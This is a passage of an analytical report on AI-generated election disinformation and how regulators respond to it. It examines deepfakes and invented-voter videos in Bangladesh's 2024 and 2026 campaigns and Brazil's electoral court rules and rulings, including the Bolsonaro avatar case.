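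Nigar denied the story on her own pages and won. Begum lost by fewer than 3,000 votes, according to BOOM (2024). The video would account for the whole margin if it led about 1,500 of her supporters to switch to her main rival. Nobody has published a count of how many voters in the seat saw it. Aman took comments such as "Good news" as a sign that viewers believed the story, but a rival's supporters could have written them to promote it.

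Forgers also faked withdrawals without AI, using a hacked account, fake profiles and *photocards*, the small graphics with a headline and logo that Bangladeshi news outlets post on Facebook. BOOM found few other political deepfakes. Sumon Rahman, a media researcher who founded the fact-checking organisation FactWatch, told BOOM that the boycott had left little reason to invest in them. Global Voices' *Bangladesh* (2024) cites a Financial Times report that pro-government news outlets and influencers had promoted AI-generated disinformation made with inexpensive tools.

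### Voters who do not exist

That changed in the summer of 2024, when a student-led uprising toppled Hasina, who fled to India. An interim government under Muhammad Yunus suspended the Awami League's activities, which kept it out of the next election. The Bangladesh Nationalist Party (BNP) and the Islamist party Jamaat-e-Islami, long-time allies, now competed for power. Awami League supporters, meanwhile, had reason to discredit the vote.

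In May 2025 Google released Veo 3, which turns a written description into a realistic eight-second video with speech. By mid-June, Jamaat supporters were using it to make street interviews in which invented characters, such as a rickshaw puller or a Hindu woman, explained why they would vote for the party. Supporters of other parties soon copied the format, and some pro-Awami League clips called for a boycott. Jamaat's head of publicity told Toma that local supporters had made the videos without central direction (*GenAI Storms Bangladesh's Pre-Election Campaigns*, 2025).

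Toma collected 70 clips, posted between 18 and 28 June, from her own Facebook feed. They had over 23 million views, an average of about 328,000, and none of those on Facebook carried an AI label. The feed tends to show popular posts, so the average for all such clips was probably lower. The people in the clips did not impersonate anyone, so the clips were not deepfakes. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI evaluation group Humane Intelligence, told Toma she considered them more dangerous than deepfakes because viewers are less on guard.

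Posting AI-generated videos was routine by the time the campaign began. In *Unlabeled AI-generated media floods election campaigns as platforms fail to enforce rules*, Islam and Abrar tracked 21 Facebook pages and profiles that regularly posted such videos, along with their YouTube and TikTok accounts, from 1 to 15 January 2026.

| Platform | AI-generated videos | Share without an AI label |
|---|---|---|
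| Facebook | 576 | 60% |
| YouTube | 181 | 94% |
| TikTok | 50 | 100% |

The total of just over 800 is a count of uploads, so a clip posted on two platforms is counted twice, and some of the videos were not about the election. The Facebook figure also overstates the labelling many users saw, because Meta's label appeared only in the main Facebook app, not on computers or in Facebook Lite, a smaller version of the app.

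In one clip, an invented police officer claimed that foreign powers wanted Jamaat in government. In another, a shopkeeper complained that BNP men ate at his stall without paying. BNP supporters used AI-generated children, as Prabowo's campaign had in Indonesia. An administrator of three of the pages told Islam and Abrar that he wanted an Islamic party in power and that the pages also earned money. The Daily Star's *They look like voters. They’re AI* describes the page Uttorbongo Television, which began in 2021 as "Human Help" and started posting political AI videos days after the election date was announced. The page's most popular clip had more than 8 million views.

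DigiBanglaTech's *AI, Misinformation and the Ballot* (2026) reported that Bangladesh banned printed posters for this election, which gave parties another reason to move online.

### The study of 72 cases

Global Voices' *How artificial intelligence and synthetic reality shaped Bangladesh’s 2026 election* (2026) gives the most detailed published breakdown of AI-generated falsehoods in the campaign. The study behind it reviewed fact-checks of AI-generated content about parties, politicians and the electoral process, and found 72 cases between December 2025 and February 2026 that had "gained significant momentum online". Global Voices does not name the fact-checkers, explain how the study measured momentum or divide the cases by platform.

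Of the cases, 49% showed politicians doing or saying things that never happened, and 28%, or 20 cases, put false quotations on photocards. The BNP was the subject of 47 cases, Jamaat of 13 and the Awami League of six. These counts show whom the content was about, but not who attacked whom. Global Voices interprets the 47 cases as an assault on the party that opponents feared most, but its examples include flattering pictures of the BNP leader, Tarique Rahman, digging a field beside a constituent and shaking hands with children. His own supporters may well have made them.

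Other organisations' counts help to test the total.

| Count | Period | AI-made cases | Out of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Voices | December to February | 72 | Not given |
| Dismislab, all political falsehoods | 11 December to 20 February | 150 | 1,185 |
| Dismislab, election falsehoods only | 11 December to 20 February | About 63 | 528 |
| FactWatch | 11 December to 17 February | About 15 | 94 |

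The Dismislab figures come from Raso's *2026 election misinformation trends*, which combined the files of nine fact-checking organisations and counted each false claim once. FactWatch's figures come from its research coordinator, Zulker Naeen, in Dhaka Tribune's *How disinformation engineered Bangladesh’s electoral narrative* (2026). A total of 72 fits between Raso's two figures if the study included some political cases that did not mention the election.

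The counts differ on format. Raso found that nearly 70% of the AI-made election cases were videos and 24% were images, so few could have been photocards. The 72-case study emphasised images and classed 20 photocards as AI-made. Anyone can forge a photocard without AI by retyping its headline in an image editor, and Naeen counted forged photocards separately from AI content. Some of the 20 may therefore be cheapfakes, and excluding all 20 would reduce the total to 52.

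The parties that AI content focused on also varied over time. Dhaka Tribune's *Bangla Fact* (2025) reported that Bangla Fact, a government-backed fact-checking agency, found that 68% of the political AI content it examined from July to September 2025 centred on the Awami League, mostly with positive messages, and 17% on the BNP.

Fact-checkers' totals miss most of the invented voters, because a fictional rickshaw puller who says he supports Jamaat makes few claims that can be disproved. Nine organisations debunked 150 AI-made political items in 72 days, while Islam and Abrar found over 800 uploads from 21 pages and their linked accounts in 15 days.

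### The last two days

Raso found 95 false claims about the election in the 48-hour silence period before polling, by far the highest daily rate before election day. He notes that only 11 of them were AI-made, but that is 5.5 a day, up from about 2.4 a day during the official campaign. Old footage and forged photocards also increased near the vote, and AI's share of the total stayed at roughly a tenth.

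False claims that candidates had withdrawn spread again on election day. AI-generated videos showed two independents, Ataur Rahman Khan Angur in Narayanganj-2 and Samiran Dewan in Khagrachhari, leaving the race and endorsing rivals. In Khagrachhari, a forged photocard also claimed that another candidate, Dharmajyoti Chakma, had withdrawn in favour of Dewan. Both men denied it, Neeti Chakma reported for Dismislab. As in Buenos Aires, the fakes had to fool people for only a few hours. Most of the other false withdrawal claims that fact-checkers found used photocards.

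### A photograph of two men drinking tea

On 12 December 2025, the day after the commission announced the election date, masked men shot Sharif Osman Hadi, a 32-year-old leader of the 2024 uprising who planned to stand for parliament in Dhaka. He died in a Singapore hospital about a week later. Before his death, a photograph spread on Facebook that seemed to show the suspected gunman, Faisal Karim Masud, having tea with Shadik Kayem, vice-president of Dhaka University's student union. Kayem came from Jamaat's student wing, so the picture suggested that people close to the party had arranged the attack.

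FactWatch declared the picture entirely AI-generated within three days of the shooting, according to DigiBanglaTech's *Fake Feeds Flood Social Media After Sharif Osman Hadi Shooting, Says FactWatch* (2025). The article does not explain how FactWatch tested the picture, but it describes how FactWatch checked related fakes. FactWatch ran a supposed image of an unmasked suspect through several AI detectors. In a six-second clip of the gunman's supposed arrest on a train, it noticed that the hand restraining him was not attached to anyone.

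The maker of the tea photograph is unknown. The clearest documented political consequence came from a simpler forgery, a photocard with the broadcaster RTV's logo. It claimed that Dhaka's police chief had linked the attackers to Jamaat and its student wing. RTV had published a real card with the same picture and a different headline. Ruhul Kabir Rizvi, a senior BNP official, relied on the forged card, not the photograph, when he made a similar accusation at a party event. He later called his remarks an "unintentional mistake".

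In January, however, the police detective chief said that Masud was involved in the Awami League's student wing, which Hadi had criticised, according to The Financial Express' *Political vendetta the reason behind Hadi murder* (2026). More fakes still appeared, including a photocard blaming the BNP's Mirza Abbas and an AI-generated picture of another student leader, Fatema Tasnim Juma, beside Masud. Islam exposed the picture in *Photo showing Juma with Osman Hadi murder suspect is AI‑generated* using SynthID, Google's tool for detecting the invisible watermark that its AI models leave in images.

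Hadi's death set off violent unrest, including attacks on newspapers and cultural institutions. Amnesty International's *Bangladesh* (2026) cites investigations by The Daily Star and Dismislab that found a direct link between online incitement and the mob attacks. The link was to posts calling for violence, and nobody has shown that the tea photograph caused any of the violence. Global Voices writes that the picture would "majorly influence" the election but gives no measurement of its effect.

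Low trust in the media may have helped such fakes, though the evidence is indirect. Raso found that more than half of the election falsehoods imitated news graphics, which makes sense only if readers still trust the outlets' logos. News outlets also weakened their own authority. Aman found that at least three news portals illustrated the 2024 vote with old pictures of queues. When Indian police arrested Masud in March 2026, several outlets published an AI-generated picture of the arrest, according to Tabassum's *Bangladeshi media used AI‑generated photo in reports on arrest*. Readers who notice such mistakes have less reason to believe an outlet when it disowns a forged card.

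### A ban on "dishonest intent"

The Election Commission's code of conduct allowed AI in campaigns, but rule 16(b) banned its use with "dishonest intent" in any election matter. Rule 16(g) barred parties, candidates and people acting for them from making or sharing false, misleading or defamatory content, with or without AI, to mislead voters or damage someone's reputation. The code did not require labels on AI content.

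A commission spokesman told Islam and Abrar that dishonest intent mainly meant spreading false information. On that reading, a video that invented a candidate's withdrawal clearly broke the code. A video of an invented Hindu woman praising Jamaat was a less clear case, because it misrepresented who was speaking but might say nothing false about a candidate. Supporters could also argue that rule 16(g) did not cover them because they were acting for themselves. The Supreme Court lawyer Jyotirmoy Barua thought the commission should have issued an explicit order requiring labels, and said in January that it still had time to do so.

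The commission does not appear to have published any penalty for AI content under either rule. B. M. Mainul Hossain, director of Dhaka University's Institute of Information Technology, told Prothom Alo for *1,185 political disinformation cases in 72 days; 45pc linked to polls* that "even the minimum initiatives that were necessary were not visible".

A 21-member team at the National Cyber Security Agency searched for harmful content around the clock and reported it to platforms through the telecommunications regulator. In late January the government said platforms had promptly removed 29% of the content reported over the previous month, according to DigiBanglaTech's *NCA Flags Election Misinformation as Platforms Take Down 29% of Reported Content* (2026). The figure covers rumours and harmful posts of every kind, so the removal rate for synthetic content is unknown.

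In December, the regulator complained that Meta, which has no office in Bangladesh, had not answered several urgent requests in time, according to DigiBanglaTech's *BTRC Flags Meta Delays Over Violent Facebook Content*. The regulator asked Meta for stronger moderation in Bangla and closer monitoring until the vote. In January, a government envoy said Meta wanted real-time contact during the election and was discussing its tools against misinformation with the commission, according to UNB's *Meta to coordinate to curb election misinformation*.

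A low removal rate does not always mean a platform has failed. Before the 2024 vote, when the authorities were arresting opposition activists, the commission under Hasina's government also asked Meta to remove disinformation. A platform that complied with every request then might have silenced the government's critics while pro-government outlets spread AI-generated falsehoods. Labels carry less of this risk because they leave the post online. Meta, YouTube and TikTok already required them for realistic AI-generated content, but the 21 pages show that the platforms enforced their own rules poorly.

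### Comments, votes and close seats

Nobody has estimated how much synthetic content circulated in Bangladesh, and no published survey appears to have asked voters what they saw or believed. Islam and Abrar cite viewers' comments as evidence that people believed the videos. One commenter on the video of an invented woman supporting Jamaat called her "little sister" and praised her understanding of religion. Some viewers probably took the characters for real people. But Chatham House's *Bangladesh election reveals a transformed political landscape* (2026) describes widespread bot-generated comments in the same campaign, so the number of approving comments is a poor measure of how many people were fooled.

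The BNP won by a landslide, although the 72-case study found more AI-made falsehoods about it than about any other party. Some of these falsehoods flattered the party's leader. As with the boycott forgery in Pakistan, the result does not show whether the falsehoods reduced the party's vote.

The Bangladeshi non-profit Activate Rights found that people had used AI to make explicit images of women candidates, according to Lokmat Times (2026). These images harmed the women whether or not they affected the vote.

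Synthetic video could most plausibly affect the result in individual seats. Raso reports that 22 constituencies were decided by fewer than 5,000 votes. A fake video of a candidate withdrawing could change the result in one of them, but it would add only one case to a national count of such videos. Hossain expects falsehoods in the coming local elections to target particular areas too, and he wants officials to prepare responses at the subdistrict and police station level.

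## Brazil, 2024 and 2026: an electoral court that writes, defines and enforces the rules

Bangladesh's Election Commission wrote a vague ban on "dishonest" AI and does not appear to have punished anyone under it. Brazil's electoral authority, the Superior Electoral Court (TSE in Portuguese), has far more power. It organises national elections, writes the campaign rules, orders platforms to take posts down and judges candidates accused of breaking the rules. It banned campaign deepfakes before the local elections of October 2024 and tightened its rules for the general election of 4 October 2026. Less than five weeks before that vote, the court had to decide what counts as a deepfake in a dispute over an AI-made video of former president Jair Bolsonaro.

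### Where the court's power comes from

The TSE has seven justices: three from the Supreme Court, two from the Superior Court of Justice (the highest court for ordinary federal law), and two lawyers appointed by the president. Regional courts handle most disputes in state and local races. The 1997 election law lets the TSE issue instructions for each election until 5 March of that year. These instructions, called *resolutions*, bind candidates, parties and online platforms.

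The same provision forbids the court to restrict rights or create penalties that the law does not contain. Kassio Nunes Marques, the rapporteur (the justice who prepares a case and votes first), cited the provision as the basis for the 2026 rules, but his vote, printed with TSE's *Resolução nº 23.755* (2026), replaces the prohibition with an ellipsis. Brazil's constitution says that a law changing the electoral process cannot apply to an election held within a year. The court treats its resolutions as regulations that carry out existing law, so rules it approved in March could apply to the October election.

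Critics can reasonably call this legislating. The court's defenders can answer that Congress had passed no federal law on AI in campaigns when the court wrote its first rules, as Santano (2025) notes in *An approach to the use of artificial intelligence in Brazilian elections*. The Supreme Court had also upheld a 2022 TSE resolution that sped up the removal of false posts.

### Labels for some content, a ban on the rest

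In February 2024 the TSE adopted Resolution 23.732, which divides AI content into two groups. Campaigns may use the first if they label it. Whoever is responsible for campaign material with AI-made images or sound must disclose this prominently and name the technology. Audio messages must open with the notice, and printed material must carry it on every page. Routine clean-up of sound and images needs no label, and neither do the customary montages that show a candidate and an ally in one photograph. Campaigns may use chatbots or avatars to communicate with voters, but they may not simulate a conversation with the candidate or any other real person. That would rule out the interactive calls in a politician's voice that Indian firms were selling in the same year.

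The second group is deepfakes, which the resolution bans when they are used to harm or favour a candidacy. It defines them as synthetic audio or video that creates, replaces or alters the image or voice of a person, living, dead or fictional. The ban applies even if the person agrees (Correio Braziliense, 2026). The legal definition is broader than ordinary usage because it would cover invented people, such as the voters in Bangladesh's street interviews, but narrower because it leaves out still pictures. A candidate who breaks the ban can lose the right to stand, or the office if already elected.

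The resolution made platforms jointly liable with the user if they failed to remove certain content immediately during the election period, including AI content without the required label. Under Brazil's internet law at the time, a platform was generally liable for a user's post only after ignoring a court order.

The two groups overlap. Electoral lawyers Coura, Liz and Gomes, in *Deepfake e Inteligência Artificial generativa*, argue that the rules treat similar cases inconsistently, because generative AI can now create from scratch what once required altering a real video. A realistic AI video of a candidate playing football is synthetic content that a label could make lawful. But it is also an AI-made likeness of a real person, and if somebody uses it to mock the candidate, the ban appears to apply even with a label. The court dealt with such a video in 2026.

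### The local elections of 2024

More than 5,500 municipalities elected mayors and councillors in October 2024. Most of the AI content that gained traction during the campaign was satire. Santano's study of AI in TikTok videos began with a similar hypothesis, that campaigns would not widely use AI for disinformation. Any such tally favours satire, because its makers post it publicly and want people to share it. A sexual image of a candidate may reach only a few hundred phones in one town, too few to count as having gained traction, and still do her serious harm.

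Several women who stood for office in 2024 were targets of sexual deepfakes. *Construindo Consensos*, a technical note from the Brasília law school IDP on regional courts' decisions from the 2024 elections, has a chapter on the subject. Azevedo, in a University of Brasília dissertation, analysed 101 regional-court rulings on deepfakes from the same elections, recording the targets, the parties, the content and the courts' reasons for finding that something was a deepfake. She concluded that deepfakes of women candidates can amount to gender-based political violence. The 101 rulings can't show how common such images were, because some women did not want the pictures seen in court and so never brought a case.

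These cases exposed a gap in the deepfake ban, which defined deepfakes as audio or video and so did not cover fake nude photographs. Victims could still rely on other laws, including a 2021 law that made political violence against women candidates a crime. The court's 2026 rules dealt with sexual images separately and included photographs.

A case from Fortaleza, a city of about 2.4 million people in the north-east, shows how long a full judgment can take. Evandro Leitão, who won the 2024 mayoral race, faced a complaint over social media campaign material that digitally altered a person's image and voice. The regional court ruled in his favour, but the TSE (2026) reversed that decision and unanimously rejected his appeal in May 2026, when he had been mayor for 16 months. The TSE treated the ban as objective, which means that a deepfake in campaign material is illegal even without proof that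 it fooled anyone or changed the race.

### What the court added in March 2026

The TSE unanimously approved Resolution 23.755 on 2 March 2026, three days before the legal deadline. Its best-known addition applies from 72 hours before voting closes until 24 hours after. It bans anyone from publishing, republishing or paying to promote new synthetic content that uses the image, voice or statements of a candidate or public figure, even if the content is labelled. Nunes Marques said the aim was to rule out unwelcome surprises at the most critical moment.

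The Slovak recording of Michal Šimečka and the Buenos Aires video of Mauricio Macri would both have broken the 72-hour rule, and a judge could have ordered their removal without deciding whether Šimečka had discussed buying votes. Unlike the deepfake ban, the rule is not limited to realistic content, so it appears to cover a new cartoon of a candidate too. It does not cover a forged opinion poll or an invented voter, because neither uses a public figure's likeness. Older synthetic content may stay online, which gives a forger a reason to publish four days before the vote instead of two. The ban on republishing could also apply to a journalist who shows a new fake to debunk it, but the article deals with campaign propaganda and a judge would probably limit it to that.

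Another addition lets a judge reverse the burden of proof, giving reasons, when manipulation is technically too hard for the complainant to demonstrate. The person who posted the content must then show how and at what stages AI was used and that the information is true. The resolution also lets electoral courts sign agreements with universities that have forensic experts. Alberto Rollo, an electoral lawyer quoted by The Rio Times, welcomed the reversed burden but warned that some disputes may still be impossible to settle before the vote, even with forensic analysis.

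The reversal could increase the liar's dividend. Suppose somebody posts a genuine, secretly made recording of a candidate accepting a bribe. The candidate can call it a deepfake, say that proving this is technically too difficult and ask the judge to make the poster prove that it is real. The source may have deleted the original file or may be afraid to come forward. The only safeguard against this is the judge's duty to give reasons. In the Slovak case, however, the same clause would have helped Šimečka, who could only deny the conversation.

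The resolution puts more work on companies:

- Platforms must take down copies of content that a court has already ordered removed, without waiting for a new order.
- They must remove some posts without any court order, including false or technically unproven claims that discredit the voting system. They have to tell users why and let them appeal.
- They must draw up a compliance plan with measurable indicators and deadlines.
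- AI services may not create sexual or nude images of candidates, and may not recommend candidates, even when a user asks.

Another clause closed a loophole that had let campaigns reward people with prizes or rankings for posting political content. The practice had little to do with AI but affected how quickly campaign clips spread. Artigo 19 (2026), a free-expression group, reported that several civil society organisations had asked for the change and that it does not apply to spontaneous posts.

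### Forty-six seconds at a party convention

Jair Bolsonaro was president from 2019 to 2022 and lost the 2022 election to Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva. By July 2026 he was serving a 27-year sentence under house arrest for leading a coup attempt, and the terms of his detention banned him from communicating publicly by any means. His Liberal Party (PL) met in São Paulo on 25 July to nominate his son, Senator Flávio Bolsonaro, for president. An AI-made video of Jair Bolsonaro appeared on a giant screen at the convention.

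The avatar began by telling the crowd, "What you see here is not me," and described itself as a simulation of Jair Bolsonaro's image and voice, according to The Next Web's *Brazil banned Bolsonaro from speaking. His AI avatar spoke anyway* (2026). It then said that he was imprisoned and silenced by an arbitrary decision. TVT News' *TSE forma maioria para não punir Flávio Bolsonaro* (2026) adds that it asked supporters to receive Flávio "with open arms" as their presidential candidate. The video lasted 46 seconds.

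The next day a federation of Lula's Workers' Party and two allied parties asked the TSE to order the video's removal and punish Flávio. The federation argued that the video was a deepfake that favoured a candidate, and that it was illegal early campaigning because the official campaign would not begin until 16 August. Flávio's team replied that the video was not a deepfake, had disclosed its use of AI, had harmed nobody and contained no real footage.

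Jair Bolsonaro's lawyer said Bolsonaro had not authorised the video and could not have done so, because he was not allowed visitors, although he had never objected to his children using his image. That statement protected Bolsonaro from a charge of breaking his house arrest, but it also meant that the words were somebody else's. Imran Khan's lawyers had carried his notes out of jail before his party cloned his voice. Bolsonaro's avatar said "I am imprisoned" without his approval, by his lawyer's account. The video disclosed that the voice was synthetic but not that Bolsonaro had no part in the text.

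Correio Braziliense's *Uso de IA na disputa divide STF e TSE* (2026) reported that two senior justices took opposing positions in public within days of each other. Nunes Marques, by then president of the TSE, said campaigns could use AI as long as they did not use it to harm someone. Alexandre de Moraes, a Supreme Court justice, warned that authorising the video could be a serious violation of Bolsonaro's house arrest, and that using his image to suggest he was campaigning could be electoral disinformation. Nunes Marques's remark seems to conflict with the 2024 resolution, which bans deepfakes that favour a candidate as well as those that harm one. In the same week, the TSE's *Boletim da Diretoria de Assuntos Internacionais* (2026) reported that Dias Toffoli, another TSE justice, had stressed the rigour of Brazil's AI rules at a seminar in the Dominican Republic.

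### A football match on Instagram

While the avatar case was pending, the court decided a smaller case under the same rules, this time with the Liberal Party as the complainant. On 13 June, Lindbergh Farias, a federal deputy from the Workers' Party, had posted an Instagram video of an invented football match in which Lula's team beat Flávio Bolsonaro's. The caption linked the Bolsonaro family to militias and organised crime. The Liberal Party argued that unlabelled AI images of its candidate came close to being a deepfake.

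According to TSE's *Referendo na Medida Liminar na Representação nº 0601093-32.2026.6.00.0000* (2026), the rapporteur, André Mendonça, wrote that satire, exaggeration and football metaphors are normal political speech, but ordered Farias to take the video down because it showed real people realistically and had no visible AI notice. He reasoned that a playful tone did not remove the risk, because people watch short videos on social media without context and with little attention. Instagram had 24 hours to comply. Mendonça refused the party's wider requests, which included automatic blocking of identical copies and a warning to other platforms, because they might also restrict legitimate criticism and news reports. All seven justices upheld the order on 14 August.

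The account had some 727,000 followers, but the video had only about 30,600 views in a country with more than 150 million voters. More people probably learned of the case through the justices' attention than watched the video.

Mendonça's order let Farias repost the video with a label. Floriano de Azevedo Marques agreed with the result but not with that reasoning. He held that omitting a label and inventing speech for electoral purposes are separate offences, and that the second applies whether or not the video could mislead anyone and whether it attacks or flatters. He considered such a video false because it makes someone appear to say what they never said. In his view, voters should decide on the basis of real events, so a label would not make the video lawful. The same disagreement arose again in the avatar case two and a half weeks later.

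### The ruling of 1 September

By mid-August the justices disagreed about how far the ban reached and what penalties to apply, according to *O que esperar do veredicto do TSE sobre o uso de deepfakes* (Fuzeira, 2026). On 25 August, in another decision, Mendonça ordered the removal of a video that Flávio's campaign said was AI-made. He also proposed defining a deepfake as synthetic audio or video realistic enough to produce a false perception of authenticity (Agência Brasil, *Mendonça propõe tese para julgamento sobre deep fake no TSE*, 2026). More than 50 pending cases, including complaints about faked political support and polls that never took place, depended on how the court settled these questions (Jornal de Brasília, *TSE julga proibição de deepfakes e pode impactar mais de 50 ações*, 2026).

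The full court ruled on 1 September that a deepfake is content created or manipulated with AI or equivalent technology that creates, reproduces or alters the image, voice or statements of a living, dead or fictional person. The content must also be realistic enough to simulate a real recording, which was a new requirement. The 2024 text covers any synthetic audio or video that alters a person's likeness, however crude.

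The justices also voted 4 to 3 not to punish Flávio or order the video's removal. Meio News' *TSE decide que só IA com elevado nível de realidade é irregular* (2026) lists Nunes Marques, Mendonça, Toffoli and Antonio Carlos Ferreira in the majority, with Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, Azevedo Marques and Estela Aranha dissenting. All three justices from the Supreme Court voted with the majority. Bolsonaro had appointed Nunes Marques and Mendonça to that court and Lula had appointed Toffoli, so the vote did not split neatly by appointing president.

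Reports conflict on what a separate 5 to 2 vote decided. AP (2026) reported that it settled the definition of a deepfake, while Meio News and TVT News reported that it limited the deepfake ban to electoral propaganda, meaning material that seeks votes. The Brazilian version is more likely to be right, because Meio News names the two who lost on that point, Cueva and Azevedo Marques, and their position fits what Azevedo Marques had written in August. That version also explains Aranha's votes, since she seems to have agreed that the ban covers only propaganda but thought the avatar video was propaganda.

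The wording of the 2024 resolution allows either reading. Its article on manipulated content opens by prohibiting certain uses "in electoral propaganda". The paragraph on deepfakes that follows does not repeat those words and refers only to harming or favouring a candidacy. Reading that paragraph as part of its article leads to the majority's view, while reading it as a separate rule leads to the dissenters'.

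Nunes Marques gave three main reasons for the majority's view that the candidate's launch was not propaganda. First, the convention was an event for party members, and *TSE forma maioria para não punir Flávio por vídeo de Bolsonaro* (Abrão, 2026) quotes him as saying that support addressed to them is not necessarily propaganda directed at the electorate. Second, streaming the event on YouTube did not automatically change that. Third, the avatar mentioned the office Flávio was seeking but did not explicitly ask for votes, as Bahia Notícias' *TSE livra Flávio Bolsonaro de punição por avatar de IA* reports. Nunes Marques added that using AI at a party convention does not by itself show an intention to get around election law.

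The dissenters argued that the AI manipulation mattered whether or not the video explicitly asked for votes. Cueva, who opened the dissent, had also been rapporteur in the Fortaleza case, where the court applied the ban without asking whether anyone was deceived. The two decisions are compatible, because the Fortaleza material was plainly campaign propaganda. But a convention streamed on YouTube is a weak example of a private event. Its organisers must have expected clips of the avatar to spread, and Reuters, AFP and Bloomberg all covered it.

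The decision is harder to reconcile with the football case. Both videos appeared before the official campaign, but the court treated the hostile one as early propaganda and the flattering one as a message to party members. The majority could point to real differences, since Farias posted his video publicly without a label and the avatar said it was a simulation. But if those differences are decisive, a party can show a realistic avatar of its leader at every internal meeting before 16 August and stream the meetings without breaking the ban.

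Reports also differ on whether the avatar was a deepfake. Ribeiro (2026) wrote in *Brazil's electoral court defines deepfakes. And lets one go* that the court had found it was not. AP wrote that the court had found the deepfake was not a political advertisement. The majority's published reasons concern propaganda, not realism, which favours AP's account. It therefore seems unsettled whether a lifelike avatar with a spoken disclaimer counts as a deepfake. Under Mendonça's proposal of 25 August, a video that opens with an admission that it is fake would have had a good defence, since it hardly creates a false perception of authenticity. The adopted test is whether the content could simulate a real recording, and this video could.

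The table gives the likely position during the official campaign, after the ruling.

| Campaign material | Earlier in the campaign | From 72 hours before voting closes |
|---|---|---|
| Cartoon of a candidate | Legal with a label | New items banned |
| Realistic AI video of a candidate speaking, with consent and a label | Banned | Banned |
| Realistic AI video of an invented voter | Banned, because the definition includes fictional people | Banned |
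| Text written by a chatbot | Legal without a label, because the labelling rule covers images and sound | Legal, unless it invents a public figure's words |

Brazil therefore treats a clone made with a leader's consent as strictly as South Korea does, but only in propaganda, and it has no equivalent of South Korea's fixed 90-day window.

### What circulated in 2026

Lupa, the fact-checking agency that had found at least 40 viral items between February and June, ran a larger count called VigIA. It recorded 920 AI-made items in 40 days, of which 554 were deepfakes. About 40% carried a label, compared with 27% in an earlier survey of 137 cases.

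The rise from 27% to 40% does not show that campaigns complied more, because the two counts may have drawn on different sources. A survey that starts from complaints or fact-checks will contain more deception, and so fewer labels, than one that also covers official party accounts. Labelling is also the wrong test of compliance for the 554 deepfakes, because realistic deepfakes are illegal in campaign propaganda even when labelled.

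VigIA's total is not comparable with Lupa's earlier figure, which covered only viral items, and neither measures prevalence. VigIA's count still gives a rough idea of the size of the court's task. The more than 50 cases waiting for the September ruling are fewer than one for every ten of the 554 deepfakes VigIA recorded. Lupa's category may not match the court's definition, and some of the 554 may have been jokes that no candidate would bother to challenge. But judges could not examine all such content one item at a time, which is why the resolutions put so much of the work on platforms.

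Some false endorsements drew millions of views. A million views is equivalent to less than 1% of Brazil's voters. The supposed endorser can deny such a video, but the denial may come after it has spread, as happened with Aamir Khan and Ranveer Singh in India.

Detection tools failed on some of the Brazilian material, which makes AI-generated content harder both to count and to rule on in court. Reversing the burden of proof helps only when there is a known person who must meet it. If a clip comes from an anonymous account, the judge has a doubtful detector result and nobody to question.

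### Chatbots that still gave voting advice

The March resolution forbids AI services to rank, recommend or prioritise candidates, express opinions about them or favour any of them "directly or indirectly", even when users ask them to. Nunes Marques said this would prevent algorithms from interfering in voters' decisions. Some chatbots still advised voters during the 2026 campaign.

One difficulty is that the line between information and advice is unclear. If a voter asks which candidates for governor want to privatise the water company, a correct answer might name only two. For a voter who cares only about water, that is a recommendation. Even the order of names in a list could count as prioritising. A company that wants to be safe would make its chatbot refuse every question about candidates, and voters would turn instead to search engines, relatives or WhatsApp groups, which are not subject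 to the same rule.

The chatbot rule is also harder to enforce than rules on posts. A conversation with a chatbot leaves nothing public to report, and the same question can produce different answers on different days. The court would need to ask each service a fixed set of questions many times and keep the results. The compliance plans that the resolution requires must cover the chatbot rule, and a company without a plan cannot get the accreditation the court requires to sell political promotion. Being denied accreditation matters little to an AI company that sells no political advertising. Voters can also run open-weight models on their own computers, beyond the reach of any such rule.

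The strongest argument for the ban is that a chatbot used by millions of people could shift many votes in one direction without anyone noticing. Researchers have directly tested, including in Canada in 2025, how much a conversation with a chatbot can change a person's vote.

### Censorship and weak enforcement

Complaints that the court goes too far come mostly from the right. Around the time of the avatar ruling, Flávio Bolsonaro accused Toffoli of censorship over the suspension of a campaign by Renan Santos, another politician, according to a headline in Bahia Notícias. Concern about overreach extends beyond one party. Richter (2026) reported in *Electoral Court approves restrictions on AI use in 2026 elections* that the justices wrote some of the March rules to prevent the censorship seen in earlier elections, by allowing spontaneous political expression in universities, schools and social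 movement spaces before the campaign.

The clause on voting machines deserves the most scrutiny. Platforms must remove, without a court order, claims that discredit the electronic voting system if they are false or lack technical proof. Few citizens who doubt the machines have technical proof. A platform that faces liability for leaving a post up and little penalty for removing it will tend to remove it. The user can appeal to the platform or go to court, but must then show that the post was lawful, which few people will do for one post. Supporters of the clause can point out that after Bolsonaro's defeat in 2022, false claims about the machines helped bring a crowd to Brasília that stormed Congress and the Supreme Court. That is a serious concern, but it is a stronger reason to remove false claims than unproven ones.

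The court's handling of AI cases has been more restrained than this clause. Mendonça ordered the removal of one post, allowed it back with a label and refused to block copies automatically. The avatar ruling narrowed the deepfake ban to realistic content used in propaganda. But the judges who apply these standards can change with the next appointment. Toffoli joined the TSE after the departure of Cármen Lúcia, the rapporteur for the 2024 rules, and the avatar vote was decided by one justice.

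The opposite complaint is that the rules look strict but have little effect. Most of the AI content that VigIA recorded had no label, chatbots kept advising voters, and the Fortaleza judgment came in May, 19 months after the election. The avatar decision came 38 days after the convention, when the official campaign had already begun. Until then, candidates did not know whether the ban covered a labelled video of a willing ally, and some may have avoided such videos while others risked using them.

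The largest gap in the rules is private messages. The resolution repeats a clause of the election law that exempts consensual messages between individuals, sent privately or in closed groups, from the propaganda rules. Erick Beyruth, a researcher at the Pontifical Catholic University of São Paulo, told The Rio Times that the text gives the impression that these spaces are entirely immune from election law. The September ruling may have widened the gap. If the deepfake ban applies only to propaganda, a person who forwards a deepfake to the family WhatsApp group probably does not break it. A campaign that sends the same video to thousands of strangers is not protected, but investigators would first have to trace the video back through the groups to the campaign.

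Against the charge that enforcement was weak, it can be argued that interim orders are much faster than judgments, as the 24-hour deadline in the football case shows, and that a rule can work without many convictions if it restrains the parties with the most to lose. The court had taken 804 actions by late in the campaign for the 25 October runoff. Like the number of deletion requests in South Korea, that total doesn't show whether enforcement was strong.

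Brazil's presidential campaigns also have more to lose than anonymous accounts if they break the court's rules. AP notes that television and radio advertising still shapes the race, and broadcasters must air it free of charge in fixed daily slots. Every such advertisement has a known sponsor, whose candidate could be disqualified for using a deepfake. The court can therefore penalize campaigns much more easily than anonymous users. VigIA's totals do not show how many of its 920 items came from each group.

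## Canada 2025: a systematic count of deepfakes and an experiment on persuasion

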